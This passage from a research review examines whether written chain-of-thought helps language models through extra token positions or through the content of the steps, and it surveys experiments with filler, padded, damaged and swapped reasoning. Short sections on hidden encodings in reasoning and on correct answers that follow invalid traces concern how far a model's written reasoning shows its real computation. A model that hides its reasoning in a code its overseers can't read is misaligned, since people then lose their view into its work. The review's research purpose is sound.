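| Qwen3-235B | Counting variables | Probes; patching between fillers | Either explanation |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Llama 3.1 8B | Competition maths with written reasoning | Tokens before the question; direct change to the first layer | A small prompt effect, if the gains are real |

The most useful next experiment would be to apply Baherwani and colleagues' mask to DeepSeek V3 on the equations, where filler raised accuracy by thirty points. If the gain disappeared when the mask kept the dots from attending to the question, question-specific computation would account for nearly all of it. Outside researchers can't inspect Claude Opus 4.5's vectors, so the evidence for question-specific computation in that model is still that filler helps only when it comes after the question.

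## Experiments that lengthen the reasoning but keep its content

Filler adds length without content. Another way to separate the effects of length and content is to lengthen written reasoning without adding new steps. If the longer version works better, something other than the steps must be helping. However, it is hard to lengthen the text without changing its content.

### Longer worked examples

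Jin, Yu and colleagues (2024) ran an early and influential experiment in *The Impact of Reasoning Step Length on Large Language Models*. They took prompts whose worked examples spell out their reasoning and had GPT-4 lengthen the examples in up to five ways: explaining key words, restating the question, summarising progress, checking the answer and writing an equation. GPT-3.5 then answered new questions. The table shows its accuracy in percent when the original examples were handwritten.

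| Questions | Original examples | Lengthened examples |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 64.7 | 70.1 |
| AQuA | 55.0 | 62.5 |
| MultiArith (word problems) | 93.5 | 97.0 |
| SVAMP (word problems) | 82.3 | 85.2 |
| SingleEq (word problems) | 92.1 | 89.0 |
| StrategyQA (common-sense yes-or-no questions) | 65.3 | 68.9 |
| Last letters of words | 75.0 | 77.8 |
| Coin flips | 92.7 | 97.3 |

Accuracy rose roughly in line with the number of added steps. These scores use the best number of steps for each set of questions, so they overstate the gains a little.

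Jin and colleagues then put a mistake into each worked example. In one, Joan has 10 books and Tom has 38, and the reasoning includes "10 + 8 = 48". The mistakes made little difference on arithmetic questions but did more harm on puzzles like the coin flips. Jin and colleagues concluded that the length of the reasoning matters more than its accuracy, which sounds like the computation explanation.

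The test is weaker than that, because the mistake was in a worked example, not in the reasoning about the question the model had to answer. The next line of the example also had the correct sum, 10 + 38 = 48, so GPT-3.5 could copy the layout and still do its own sums properly. In another test in the same paper, changing the numbers in the example questions so that the reasoning no longer matched them lowered accuracy on GSM8K only from 64.7% to 62.1%. The examples seem mainly to show the model how to set out an answer. The steps it then writes itself can be correct and useful, as the content explanation requires.

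The additions also changed the content, although Jin and colleagues meant to add no new information. One example is the question of whether someone in Tokyo could take a taxi to the Metropolitan Museum of Art. A lengthened version includes the two facts that settle the question, that Tokyo is the capital of Japan and that the museum is in New York. In an example about joining the last letters of four words, the added text includes the fact that the answer must have four letters. A model that learns to note the required length can catch mistakes it would otherwise miss. The longer examples therefore taught the model to work differently as well as to write more.

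Jin and colleagues also shortened the worked examples, using GPT-4 to merge neighbouring sentences without losing information. Accuracy dropped to about the level the model reached with no examples. The shorter examples probably led the model to skip steps in its own answers, so this experiment doesn't isolate the effect of length either.

### Why long answers are often wrong

Comparing the long and short answers that a model writes anyway to different questions doesn't show whether length helps, because models write more on questions they are likely to fail. Suppose a model writes about 1,000 tokens on each easy question and gets 90% right, and writes about 5,000 on each hard one and gets 30% right. Its long answers will be right far less often than its short ones, even if length has no effect on whether it gets a given question right.

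In *Between Underthinking and Overthinking*, Su, Healey and colleagues (2025) tested two reasoning models with 1.5 billion parameters on the MATH competition problems. Wrong answers averaged more than 6,000 tokens and right ones fewer than 3,000. The limit of 8,000 tokens probably widened the gap, since an answer cut off at the limit usually has no final result. *OckBench* (2025) reports that OpenAI's reasoning models also generally use more tokens on problems they solve less often.

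The size of the effect depends on the model. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) sorted answers to MATH-500 into ten groups by length. DeepSeek-R1 got 93.3% right in its best group and 44.4% in the longest. Qwen3-30B-Thinking got 84.4% right in its longest group, a few points below its best.

Comparing several answers to the same question controls for question difficulty. Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025), in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, sampled 16 answers per question from each of ten models and subtracted each question's average length and accuracy. For most models, shorter answers were still more often right.

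This doesn't show that the extra length caused the errors, because an attempt can go badly, and so run long, even on an easy question. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) resampled answers from their 32-billion-parameter model until every answer fitted under a length limit, and accuracy fell as they raised the limit. On one problem, the model went straight to the right approach when the limit was 4,000 tokens but backtracked a lot when it was 8,000. They suspect that short answers tend to be those that took the right approach from the start. Feng and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since the share of steps in abandoned approaches predicted errors better than length did.

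*Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026) points out a related problem with graphs of accuracy against thinking budget. They can average over only the answers still in progress, so the mix of answers changes along the curve. The paper proposes stopping a model partway, recording its current answer, and comparing it with the answers from several fresh continuations from the same point. At 379 points where a 1.5-billion-parameter model already had the right answer, continuing rarely made it lose that answer.

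### Short and long answers with the same plan

Wang and Reid tried to remove both kinds of difficulty. They sampled many answers to each question from the same model and paired a short answer with one at least 1.5 times as long, but only if both followed the same plan for solving the problem. Another language model judged whether the plans matched, with the numbers masked. Nobody rewrote the answers, so both were text the model would naturally produce.

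They did this for 25 models on MATH-500 and about 13 of them on GSM8K. As a check, Claude Opus 4.8 judged the MATH-500 pairs that mattered most, where one answer was right and the other wrong, and a sample of the rest. The table shows how much more accurate the long answers were, in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Models, on MATH-500 | First judge | Opus 4.8 as judge |
|---|---|---|
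| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | +1.9 (1.0 to 2.7) | +3.2 (2.2 to 4.3) |
| Independently trained reasoning models | −0.5 (−1.0 to 0.0) | −0.7 (−1.2 to −0.1) |
| Models without reasoning training | +0.4 (−1.6 to 2.3) | −2.4 (−4.6 to −0.2) |

The correlation between length and accuracy was −0.25 in ordinary samples from Qwen3-4B, but about zero among pairs with the same plan. So most of the usual link between long answers and wrong ones comes from which plan the model follows and how that attempt goes.

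Longer reasoning helped in two cases. The first was DeepSeek-R1-Distill, a family of smaller models that DeepSeek trained on solutions from R1, its large reasoning model. Other groups' models with the same starting weights, teacher and training recipe showed no gain, so Wang and Reid attribute the gain to a quirk of DeepSeek's trained weights. The second was GSM8K with models that don't reason at length, where Mistral 7B gained 7.9 points and Qwen3-0.6B gained 4.6.

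For the models without reasoning training, changing the judge moved the estimate from slightly positive to clearly negative, so the answer for those models depends on which judge decides whether two plans match. Wang and Reid say that the change only sharpened the result, but that is true only of the two groups of reasoning models.

They also had a language model that didn't know which answers were right label what the extra text in each long answer did. Elaboration and restatement were no more common in pairs where the long answer won than in pairs where it lost. Checking was more common in the wins, both for DeepSeek-R1-Distill and for the independently trained models. Substituting values back into the problem was also more common in DeepSeek's wins.

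This is decent evidence that wordiness alone does little. However, the pairs share a plan but not all their content, because a check is a new step whose result the model can use. Matching the pairs by plan also excludes cases where a model may benefit from a longer answer because it gives up on a bad plan and finds a better one.

### The same steps rewritten at two lengths

Wang and Reid's second set of experiments controls the content more tightly. They took a model's solution, had a language model write short and long versions of it, and kept only the versions that preserved its reasoning. They then gave the model the question, one of these versions and the words "The answer is". The table shows a problem based on one of theirs, in which a child has 6 toys, buys 8 more, gives away 5 and then doubles what is left. The padding is added here to illustrate a third condition, which they tested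 separately.

| Form | Text between the question and the answer |
|---|---|
| Short | 6 + 8 = 14. 14 − 5 = 9. Then 9 × 2. |
| Long | The child begins with 6 toys. Buying 8 more brings the total to 6 plus 8, or 14. Giving away 5 of these leaves 14 minus 5, or 9. Doubling what remains means working out 9 times 2. |
| Padded | 6 + 8 = 14. 14 − 5 = 9. Then 9 × 2. It was a mild afternoon and the street outside was quiet. A neighbour had left a bicycle by the gate. |

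The short and long forms contain the same three operations in the same order. In the main experiment, Wang and Reid masked the numbers in the rewrites, but not in the question, so that the model couldn't copy the result.

The rewrites were checked in two ways. One check was an algorithm that compared the operations and several other features, which worked only on mathematical questions. The other was a language model acting as judge. The number of points the long form gained on GSM8K depended heavily on which check was used.

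| Model | Algorithmic check | Language model as judge |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | +6.9 | +2.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | +5.3 | +1.4 |
| Qwen3-30B | +2.1 | −1.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | +3.1 | 0.0 |

The two checks have opposite biases. On GSM8K, the algorithm accepted 28.8% of one group of short rewrites but only 12.9% of the long ones, so the long ones that passed may have been unusually clear. The language model accepted long rewrites more readily. When Wang and Reid kept only the rewrites that passed both checks, the typical effect roughly halved.

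Across eight sets of questions and four models, the long form did better under at least one check in 25 of 32 cases. About 21 would be expected even if length made no difference and the checks erred independently, because both checks apply in 20 of the cases and only one in the other 12. The confidence intervals are more useful than this count. With the language model as judge, the long form was significantly better in 15 cases and significantly worse in six. The largest gain and the largest loss both came from simple puzzles. OLMo gained 27.6 points on joining last letters, and Qwen3-30B lost 20.6 on coin flips, where Qwen3-32B gained 16.4. More positions for computation can't easily explain a loss that large.

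The gain also depended on which model wrote the long version. On GSM8K, OLMo gained 0.6 points from long rewrites it wrote itself and 4.1 points from those written by Qwen3-32B, a much stronger model. Wang and Reid see this as a sign that the quality of the prose matters, but the stronger model's versions were also longer, typically by 17 to 45%.

### Removing the numbers

Wang and Reid also replaced every number in the rewrites with a placeholder, and the advantage of the long form grew to a median of 3.24 times its original size. For Qwen3-4B on the SVAMP word problems, the advantage rose from 0.5 to 22.6 points. They argue that length alone can't explain this, since replacing the numbers removes information but no tokens.

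The toy problem shows why the gap might grow. Without its numbers, the short form is a row of placeholders joined by a plus, a minus and a times sign. The long form still describes buying, giving away and doubling, so the model can match each operation to the question. The two texts therefore no longer contain the same information, and the comparison doesn't test length alone. The same concern applies to the main experiment, which also masked the numbers in the rewrites. The later test used a different placeholder and sampled the model's answers at random, and Wang and Reid don't establish which change made the advantage grow. They warn that text altered this heavily is unlike anything the model normally reads, and they treat the result as a stress test.

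### Padding a short solution

The padded form comes from a separate experiment, in which Wang and Reid left the numbers in. They took correct solutions to GSM8K problems, rewrote them at four lengths and cut off the final step. They also padded the shortest version, which averaged 19 words, with fluent text containing no reasoning. They aimed to match the longest version, which averaged about 285 words, but the padded text averaged about 119, so it is fairer to compare it with the third version, which averaged about 139.

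| Model | Padded compared with short | Third version compared with padded |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | +4.9 | +24.7 |
| Phi-3-mini | +1.1 | +11.7 |
| Yi-1.5 9B | −2.1 | +5.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | +1.0 | +5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | −2.5 | +7.1 |
| Qwen3-30B | −1.1 | +2.1 |

Padding recovered almost none of the gain for five of the six models. The exception was Mistral, which gained a statistically significant 4.9 points from padding, about a sixth of its total gain at this length. Wang and Reid's summary that padding recovers none of the gain is therefore slightly too strong. Still, texts of similar length but different content gave very different results.

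It is unclear how far this result generalises. Most of these models are small, and three belong to a family that has often failed to benefit from filler in other tests. A stronger model such as Opus 4.5 might use the padding better. The experiment also supplied all the text in the prompt, so the extra words added only parallel computation.

Added text can also restate the reasoning. In *Structured Thoughts For Improved Reasoning And Context Pruning*, Sarwar, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) trained models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on maths solutions with a short summary after each step. Each summary repeats the step's conclusion, so it adds length and clarity but no new result. These models performed up to 8.08% better on reasoning benchmarks than models trained on the solutions without summaries. That gain alone doesn't show whether the clearer layout or the extra length was responsible.

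### Whether the first tokens help more than the later ones

Wang and Reid conclude that the function of the extra tokens matters, not their number. Their experiments support this for the tokens they compared, but most of those were added to existing reasoning. A comparison might be between a 2,000-token answer and a 3,000-token one. Opus 4.5 got most of its gain on arithmetic from counting to 30. If extra positions stop helping that early, both answers already have the full benefit, and comparing them won't reveal it.

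Good evidence suggests that early reasoning tokens improve accuracy more than later ones. In *How Well do LLMs Compress Their Own Chain-of-Thought?*, Lee, Che and Peng (2025) gave models 31 instructions for shortening their reasoning. On a set of maths questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 48% with almost no reasoning (8 tokens on average), 77% when it wrote only numbers and equations (130 tokens) and 81% with ordinary step-by-step reasoning (324 tokens). The first 122 extra tokens added 29 points, and the next 194 added four.

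Lee and colleagues found that nearly all the instructions fell on the same curve of accuracy against length, whether the model wrote bullet points, dropped its spaces or reasoned in Chinese. They concluded that the length of the reasoning matters far more than its composition. For most questions, they also found a minimum number of tokens, about 53 in one case, below which the model usually failed and above which it usually succeeded.

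This need not contradict Wang and Reid, because every instruction still let the model write relevant steps, and Lee and colleagues expect that pure white space would do worse. The content explanation also predicts a minimum length if a problem needs a certain number of written results. Lee and colleagues' curve shows that shortening the reasoning too far lowers accuracy, but not whether this is because the model loses steps or positions.

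*VERS* (2026) found a similar pattern with longer reasoning. It let a reasoning model think until its answer had settled, typically after about 540 tokens. Making the model answer at that point lowered its score by 3.9 points compared with letting it continue as usual for another 2,388 tokens. Steering its internal activations so that it continued for only 588 tokens lowered its score by 0.3 points, well within the margin of error. The model apparently needed only about a quarter of the further thinking.

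An average near zero can also hide differences between questions. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) reports that length is related to accuracy mainly on questions that a model solves some of the time, because the model solves easy questions at nearly any length and fails questions beyond its ability at every length.

Wang and Reid acknowledge that they can't put a lower bound on how much computation contributes. Their results show that extra tokens don't all help equally, but not how much the first few positions contribute. The padding experiment comes closest to testing this. Supplying the 19-word solution raised accuracy by 5 to 73 points over a direct answer, depending on the model. But every padded text also contained that solution, so there was no condition with 19 words of filler alone.

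### Forcing a model to think longer

Some methods make a reasoning model continue after it tries to stop. Muennighoff and colleagues blocked the token that ends the model's thinking and added the word "Wait". Repeating this raised their model's score on AIME 2024 from 50% to 57%, a gain of two problems out of 30. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) also reports that accuracy rose at first in small reasoning models. On GSM8K, it rose from 82.2% to 87.3% as the average thinking grew from 385 to 1,100 tokens, then fell at much greater lengths.

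The content of the reasoning grows along with its length in these experiments, although the gains are sometimes taken as evidence for length. In one of Muennighoff and colleagues' examples, the model counts two r's in "raspberry" and starts to end its reasoning. After "Wait" is added, the added tokens contain a second count, in which the model rereads the question, goes through the word again and finds three.

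New content can also lower accuracy. *The Markovian Thinker* (2025) forced a small DeepSeek-R1-Distill model to continue in the same way. Its thinking grew from about 17,000 to 25,000 tokens, and its accuracy steadily declined. In one case the paper describes, the model reached the correct solution and confirmed it after two forced restarts, but then reopened parts it had settled and ended with a wrong answer.

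Muennighoff and colleagues also compared different ways of forcing the model to continue, each applied twice. The table shows accuracy in percent. GPQA Diamond is a set of 198 graduate-level science questions.

| Text added when the model tried to stop | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model allowed to stop | 50.0 | 93.0 | 57.6 |
| Nothing | 50.0 | 90.2 | 55.1 |
| "Alternatively" | 50.0 | 92.2 | 59.6 |
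| "Hmm" | 50.0 | 93.0 | 59.6 |
| "Wait" | 53.3 | 93.0 | 59.6 |

Making the model continue without adding a word raised none of the three scores and lowered two. If extra length were enough, the model should have gained something from this. The three words differed from one another by only one problem on AIME and four on MATH-500.

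## Experiments that keep the length but damage the reasoning

Researchers can also keep the reasoning about as long as before but make its steps wrong or irrelevant. If damaged steps help as much as correct ones, the meaning of the steps can't be the only reason written reasoning helps. If accuracy falls, length alone isn't enough, though wrong text can also mislead a model, which blank text can't do. Much depends on whether the damage is in the prompt's worked examples, the model's own reasoning or its training data.

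### Invalid worked examples

In *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Wang, Min and colleagues (2022) damaged the worked examples in the prompt. In one example, Leah has 32 chocolates, her sister has 42, and they eat 35. The correct version adds 32 and 42, then subtracts 35, which leaves 39. The invalid version calculates that the sister has 10 more than Leah, adds 35 to get 45, then subtracts 6 without explanation, which also leaves 39. The table shows the accuracy of InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant, on 800 GSM8K questions.

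| Worked examples in the prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Answers only | 15.4% |
| Correct reasoning | 48.5% |
| Invalid reasoning | 39.5% |
| Reasoning in scrambled order | 23.1% |
| Reasoning and answer from an unrelated problem | 11.0% |

Wang and colleagues stress that the invalid examples preserved over 80% of the accuracy, but the examples preserved about 73% of the gain over answers alone (24 of 33 points). The loss is very unlikely to be due to chance. On 196 questions, only one of the two kinds of examples led to the right answer, and on 134 of these it was the correct examples, which gives a McNemar statistic of 26.

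The bigger problem, which also affected Jin and colleagues' mistaken examples, is that damaging the examples didn't damage the reasoning the model wrote itself. When InstructGPT's answer was right, its own steps were almost always valid.

The unrelated examples are more informative because they did change the model's own steps. In 15 of 20 outputs that Wang and colleagues read, the reasoning had nothing to do with the question, and accuracy was lower than with no reasoning. If extra tokens helped whatever their content, some of the gain should have remained. However, the irrelevant text may have led the model to answer a different question, which could hide a benefit from the extra tokens.

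Schaeffer, Pistunova and colleagues (2023), in *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains*, repeated the test with OpenAI's Codex on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 difficult tasks. One of their invalid examples simplifies "not not True" to "not True" on the grounds that English doesn't allow multiple negatives. On average, Codex scored almost as well with invalid examples as with valid ones, and better than with examples that gave only answers. Schaeffer and colleagues also found mistakes in three of the handwritten prompts that earlier researchers had used as correct, including −61 × −3 = 123. They scored only the final answers, so Codex may have ignored the bad logic, as InstructGPT did.

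Invalid reasoning in the examples mattered even less with newer models. *Can ChatGPT Defend its Belief in Truth?* (2023) reused Wang and colleagues' invalid examples on GSM8K. ChatGPT scored 79.2% and GPT-4 scored 89.5%, barely different from their scores with correct examples.

### Cutting short or damaging the model's own reasoning

Lanham and colleagues altered the reasoning of their 175-billion-parameter assistant. In one test, they cut the reasoning off after each sentence and asked the assistant for an answer. In another, a second model rewrote one sentence to contain a mistake, and the assistant continued from there. In one algebra problem, 30% of a population own a television, and 24% of those own at least four, so the answer is 7.2%. When the rewritten sentence changed 24% to 20%, the assistant worked out 6%, which wasn't among the options, and chose 4.67%.

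The table gives a score for how often the final answer changed, from 0 (never) to 1 (always), averaged over the places where they intervened.

| Test | Reasoning cut short | Mistake added | Accuracy gain from full reasoning, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | +15.3 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | +1.0 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.12 | 0.21 | +3.8 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a continuation) | 0.12 | 0.23 | −4.7 |
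| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.11 | 0.20 | +4.4 |
| OpenBookQA (school science) | 0.07 | 0.15 | +2.7 |
| ARC Challenge (school science) | 0.05 | 0.11 | +2.3 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | +0.8 |

Damage changed the most answers on AQuA, the only test where reasoning helped a lot. The assistant could nearly always solve ARC Easy without reasoning, so neither the steps nor the extra positions could help much there. On seven of the eight tests, reasoning also changed the answers of a 13-billion-parameter model more often than those of the 175-billion-parameter one, which could presumably answer more questions without reasoning.

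A model can also still answer correctly because it repairs the damaged reasoning. Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, tested nine reasoning models on problems that all nine could solve, including 600 in maths. They replaced or extended one step with random characters, a Wikipedia paragraph, a false mathematical fact or other material, and the model then continued. In most cases, the models nearly always recovered. But some kinds of damage made the reasoning more than 200% longer, and recovery often began with expressions of doubt such as "wait". Recovery therefore doesn't show that the content of the steps is unimportant, since the model may have written new, correct steps after the damaged one.

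Damaging a step can also exaggerate its importance. Written solutions often end with a line such as "The answer is 24", which a model can copy. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, gave Qwen2.5-3B ready-made GSM8K solutions and damaged the last third of each, keeping the length the same. Accuracy fell by 76 points. When Garcia first removed only the line stating the answer, similar damage lowered accuracy by only four points. The large drop had come mostly from the model copying a wrong answer.

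Garcia also paired correct reasoning with a wrong final line. Models with about 7 billion parameters got almost nothing right, while Qwen2.5-32B followed the wrong line only about 1% of the time. So a test on a small model may measure copying more than the model's use of intermediate steps.

### Changing a step that the answer depends on

Garcia also used 60 artificial problems with no answer line to copy. The early steps named the quantities that later steps needed, and models mostly failed the problems without the steps. Damaging the first third of the reasoning removed information but kept the length the same, and accuracy fell by 77 points. This supports the content explanation.

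A drop in accuracy could still mean that the damage disrupted the model in some general way. A sharper test is to change one value and work out in advance which answer should follow. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) checks whether the model switches to the predicted answer. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) also includes a placebo, an edit that preserves the meaning and should not change the answer.

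Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, ran such a test on Qwen2.5-1.5B after fine-tuning it to write out multiplications and to find the path with the highest total through a grid of numbers. In one multiplication, 8493 × 7, they changed a carried digit from 2 to 4. The model then wrote 59,471, the result that follows from the new digit, instead of 59,451. More processing at the extra positions can't explain why the answer changed to that particular wrong number.

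Changing a written value didn't always change the answer. When Zhu and colleagues changed a carried digit in 7967 × 1000, the next digit changed but the product stayed the same, because the model seems to copy a number when it multiplies by 1. Such shortcuts were the most common reason edits failed in multiplication, so a model can write a correct, relevant value without using it.

Zhu and colleagues also tested the reverse, shortening the training solutions but keeping the results. They removed everything except numbers and symbols, and accuracy on multiplication stayed about the same or rose. So accuracy on these tasks depended more on the stored results than on the length.

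### Training on reasoning from the wrong problem

The most striking results for damaged reasoning come from training. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained models with about 380 million parameters from scratch to find a path through a maze on a 30 × 30 grid. Before giving the path, most of the models wrote a trace that logged the steps of a search algorithm called A*. A* repeatedly explores the cell with the lowest sum of the distance travelled so far and the estimated distance to the goal. The trace records every cell that A* adds to its list of cells to explore, and every cell it finishes exploring, so a program can check each entry.

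Valmeekam and colleagues trained one model on correct traces and another on the same mazes and paths, but with each trace taken from a different maze. They trained a third model on the paths alone. Each model was trained on 500,000 mazes generated with Wilson's algorithm, which produces mazes without loops. They also trained a second pair of models on mazes with randomly placed walls, which can contain loops. The table shows the percentage of 1,000 test mazes for which each model found a valid path.

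| Test mazes | Loop-free training: paths only | Loop-free training: correct traces | Loop-free training: swapped traces | Random-wall training: correct traces | Random-wall training: swapped traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson (loop-free) | 10.0 | 79.9 | 83.3 | 40.8 | 45.8 |
| Kruskal (loop-free) | 6.9 | 83.2 | 85.0 | 44.6 | 51.0 |
| Depth-first (loop-free) | 0.0 | 54.0 | 52.6 | 19.9 | 29.0 |
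| Drunkard's walk (caves) | 0.1 | 0.0 | 11.7 | 62.1 | 95.4 |
| Random walls | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 56.2 | 89.1 |

On Wilson mazes, swapped traces raised accuracy from 10.0% to 83.3%, slightly more than correct ones did, although none of the traces the model wrote was valid for its maze. The swapped-trace models also did better on most kinds of maze they hadn't seen in training. Random variation between training runs probably doesn't explain the largest gaps, because with a different random starting point, the swapped-trace model still led on random-wall mazes by 86.8% to 64.9%.

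This is strong evidence that a trace can help without describing a correct solution. But Valmeekam and colleagues didn't train a model on blank tokens of the same length, so the gain could come from the extra positions or from something in the traces. A trace from another maze still shows how coordinates, neighbouring cells and distances work, so training on it may have taught the model about grids in general. In that case, part of the gain would come from better weights, as in some of the pause-token experiments.

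Valmeekam and colleagues' experiment with a pretrained model gives some support to this. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 50,000 Wilson mazes, with the traces written in ordinary language. On new Wilson mazes, the model found 99.7% of the paths after training on paths alone, 98.0% with swapped traces and 100% with correct ones. On drunkard's-walk mazes, it found 61.5% with paths alone, 38.1% with swapped traces and 53.4% with correct ones. Swapped traces beat paths alone on only one of the five kinds of maze, and by half a point, so they gave this model almost no benefit. The researchers nevertheless call these results largely consistent with the main experiment.

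Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, tried the same swap on artificial grade-school maths problems. A typical problem gives the number of manatees in a salt marsh and the number of organs in each one, and asks for the total number of organs. All arithmetic is modulo 23. They trained models with 124 million parameters on problems of up to 15 operations and tested them on problems of up to 23 operations. For some models, they replaced the opening sentences of the training traces with a jumble of the same tokens.

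| Training trace | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0% | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| First 10% of sentences jumbled | 99.9% | 98.5% | 83.9% | 60.1% |
| First 30% jumbled | 98.6% | 74.9% | 43.5% | 27.8% |
| All jumbled | 66.6% | 4.8% | 1.8% | 1.2% |
| From another problem | 81.7% | 19.9% | 16.5% | 17.4% |
| None | 87.6% | 24.7% | 18.0% | 17.7% |

The model with swapped traces answered 81.7% of the problems in the training range correctly, compared with 87.6% for the model without traces. Always answering zero would score about 15%. The swapped-trace model did worse than the model without traces at every level from five operations upwards. Here, a long stretch of irrelevant text before the answer didn't help.

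Puduppully and colleagues suggest that the two tasks differ in what makes a problem harder. The unfamiliar mazes have a different layout on a grid of the same size, while the harder maths problems need more sequential steps. That difference fits the proofs, since irrelevant text can't store intermediate results for a long serial calculation. It doesn't explain why swapped traces gave worse results than no traces in the maths experiment, though learning to write the irrelevant traces may have taken up some of the small model's capacity.

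### Correct answers after invalid steps

A model trained only on correct traces can also reach the right answer after an invalid one. In Puduppully and colleagues' experiment, 0.5% of correct answers followed an invalid trace at 15 operations, 7.5% at 20 and 31.6% at 23. The model may have worked out these answers somewhere other than in the text, but these percentages alone don't show that it did.

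Many of these correct answers could still have come from the written numbers, despite the errors in the traces. Of the 750 invalid traces with correct answers at 23 operations, 352 broke the required format so badly that the checking program couldn't read them. Another 377 had a step that used the wrong quantity. In 234 of these, the mistake didn't change the value. For example, if there are 21 manatees in the marsh and each has 21 salivary glands, using one number in place of the other is a logical error, but the result is the same. In 119 more, a later multiplication by zero removed the error.

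In the maze experiment, a model trained on correct traces from random-wall mazes wrote a valid trace before 81.1% of the correct paths it found on such mazes. Valmeekam and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to reward correct paths. Accuracy rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of correct paths with a valid trace fell to 43.4%. Their check is strict, because one illegal entry invalidates a trace that can be thousands of tokens long, and the other entries may still be useful. Still, the model clearly became better at finding paths without becoming better at writing valid traces.

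### Conditions that would separate the explanations

The success of damaged reasoning doesn't prove the computation explanation, because damaged reasoning, unlike blank text, keeps the format and vocabulary of the task and often some of the facts. In the jumbled maths traces, for example, no person could follow the opening of a trace with 30% of its sentences jumbled, but the names and values are still there for later steps to use. That may be why the model scored 74.9% at 15 operations, compared with 24.7% without a trace.

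When the model writes the damaged text itself, the tokens it chooses also feed into its later steps and could carry information in a code that readers don't recognise. Ramji and colleagues showed that training can produce useful strings of tokens with no ordinary meaning. Lanham and colleagues looked for a code in ordinary reasoning by having another model, which couldn't see the question, reword the beginning of each solution. Accuracy stayed almost the same on nearly all the tests, so the exact wording probably didn't matter for the tested model.

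The maze models are also unlikely to use a code before reinforcement learning. They learned to imitate traces chosen without regard to the maze, so this training didn't encourage them to encode anything about the maze in their choice of tokens. Reinforcement learning could encourage a code, because it rewards any trace that leads to a correct path. After reinforcement learning, the swapped-trace model's accuracy on Wilson mazes rose from 83.3% to 99.5%.

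Two more conditions would help separate these possibilities in the maze experiment. The first would train a model with blanks in place of the traces. The number of blanks should match the typical trace length but not depend on the maze, since the length of a correct trace indicates how hard the maze is. The second would give a model a trace from another maze in its input, in both training and testing, instead of having it write one.

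| Text before the path | Extra positions | Format and vocabulary of a search | The model's own tokens feed back |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | No | No |
| Blanks supplied in the input | Yes | No | No |
| Another maze's trace, supplied in the input | Yes | Yes | No |
| Another maze's trace, written by the model | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Valmeekam and colleagues tested only the first and last of these, which scored 10.0% and 83.3% on Wilson mazes. If blanks alone brought accuracy close to 83%, the extra positions would be enough, as the computation explanation predicts. If blanks failed but a supplied trace worked, the format and vocabulary would matter. If only traces the model wrote itself worked, the likely causes would be feedback from its own tokens or what it learned from predicting them. Testing the swapped-trace model without any trace would help show how much of its gain came from better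 weights.

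## Experiments where added length lowers accuracy

Extra tokens can let a model do more computation and still lower its accuracy, because longer text also has harmful effects. A change in accuracy measures only the net effect. If blank tokens help a model solve 60 more questions out of 1,000 but make it fail 60 it would otherwise have solved, its score stays the same.

### Where the cost comes from

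One way added length can lower accuracy is by reducing the relevant text's share of attention. In the softmax formula given earlier, added tokens enlarge the sum that every weight is divided by. Suppose the relevant text and the rest of the prompt each contribute 100 to that sum, so the relevant text gets 50% of the attention. Adding a thousand blanks that contribute 0.01 each would lower its share only to 48%, while adding ten sentences that resemble the relevant text and contribute 20 each would lower it to 25%.

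In *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, Liu (2026) hid a statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" in longer text and asked small models for the code. Qwen2.5-1.5B got 96 to 100% right with 8,000 to 32,000 tokens of neutral text, such as random words. It got 11 to 21% right when the neutral text was replaced with similar statements, some of which gave the river a different code.

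Added text can also push the relevant text further from the answer, and a model may have had little training in using information across long gaps. Finally, the model may respond differently to a long prompt, for example by refusing to answer or writing less reasoning.

### The same problem at five lengths

In *Same Task, More Tokens*, Levy, Jacoby and Goldberg (2024) ran an early controlled test with 300 true-or-false problems. Each problem depends on two facts, such as that Julie is younger than Julian and that Samantha is younger than Julie. The model has to determine whether Samantha is younger than Julian. Levy and colleagues expanded each fact into a paragraph and added text to produce versions of about 250, 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 tokens. The average accuracy of five models, including GPT-4 and Gemini Pro, fell from 92% at the shortest length to 68% at the longest.

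They also varied the added text:

- **Copies of the two paragraphs.** Accuracy still fell, though less for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. This is surprising, because the copies contain nothing irrelevant and keep the facts close to the answer.
- **Paragraphs from other problems.** Levy and colleagues left out any that mentioned the same people, so nothing contradicted the facts.
- **Passages from books.** For most models, these did more harm than paragraphs from other problems, although the researchers had expected them to be easier to ignore.

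The drop in accuracy from adding book passages is hard to reconcile with Liu's finding that neutral text barely lowers accuracy. The tasks may explain the difference, since combining two facts is harder than looking up one.

Accuracy fell as length increased, wherever the two paragraphs were placed. It was usually higher when they were next to each other than when other text separated them, and it was often highest when they came last.

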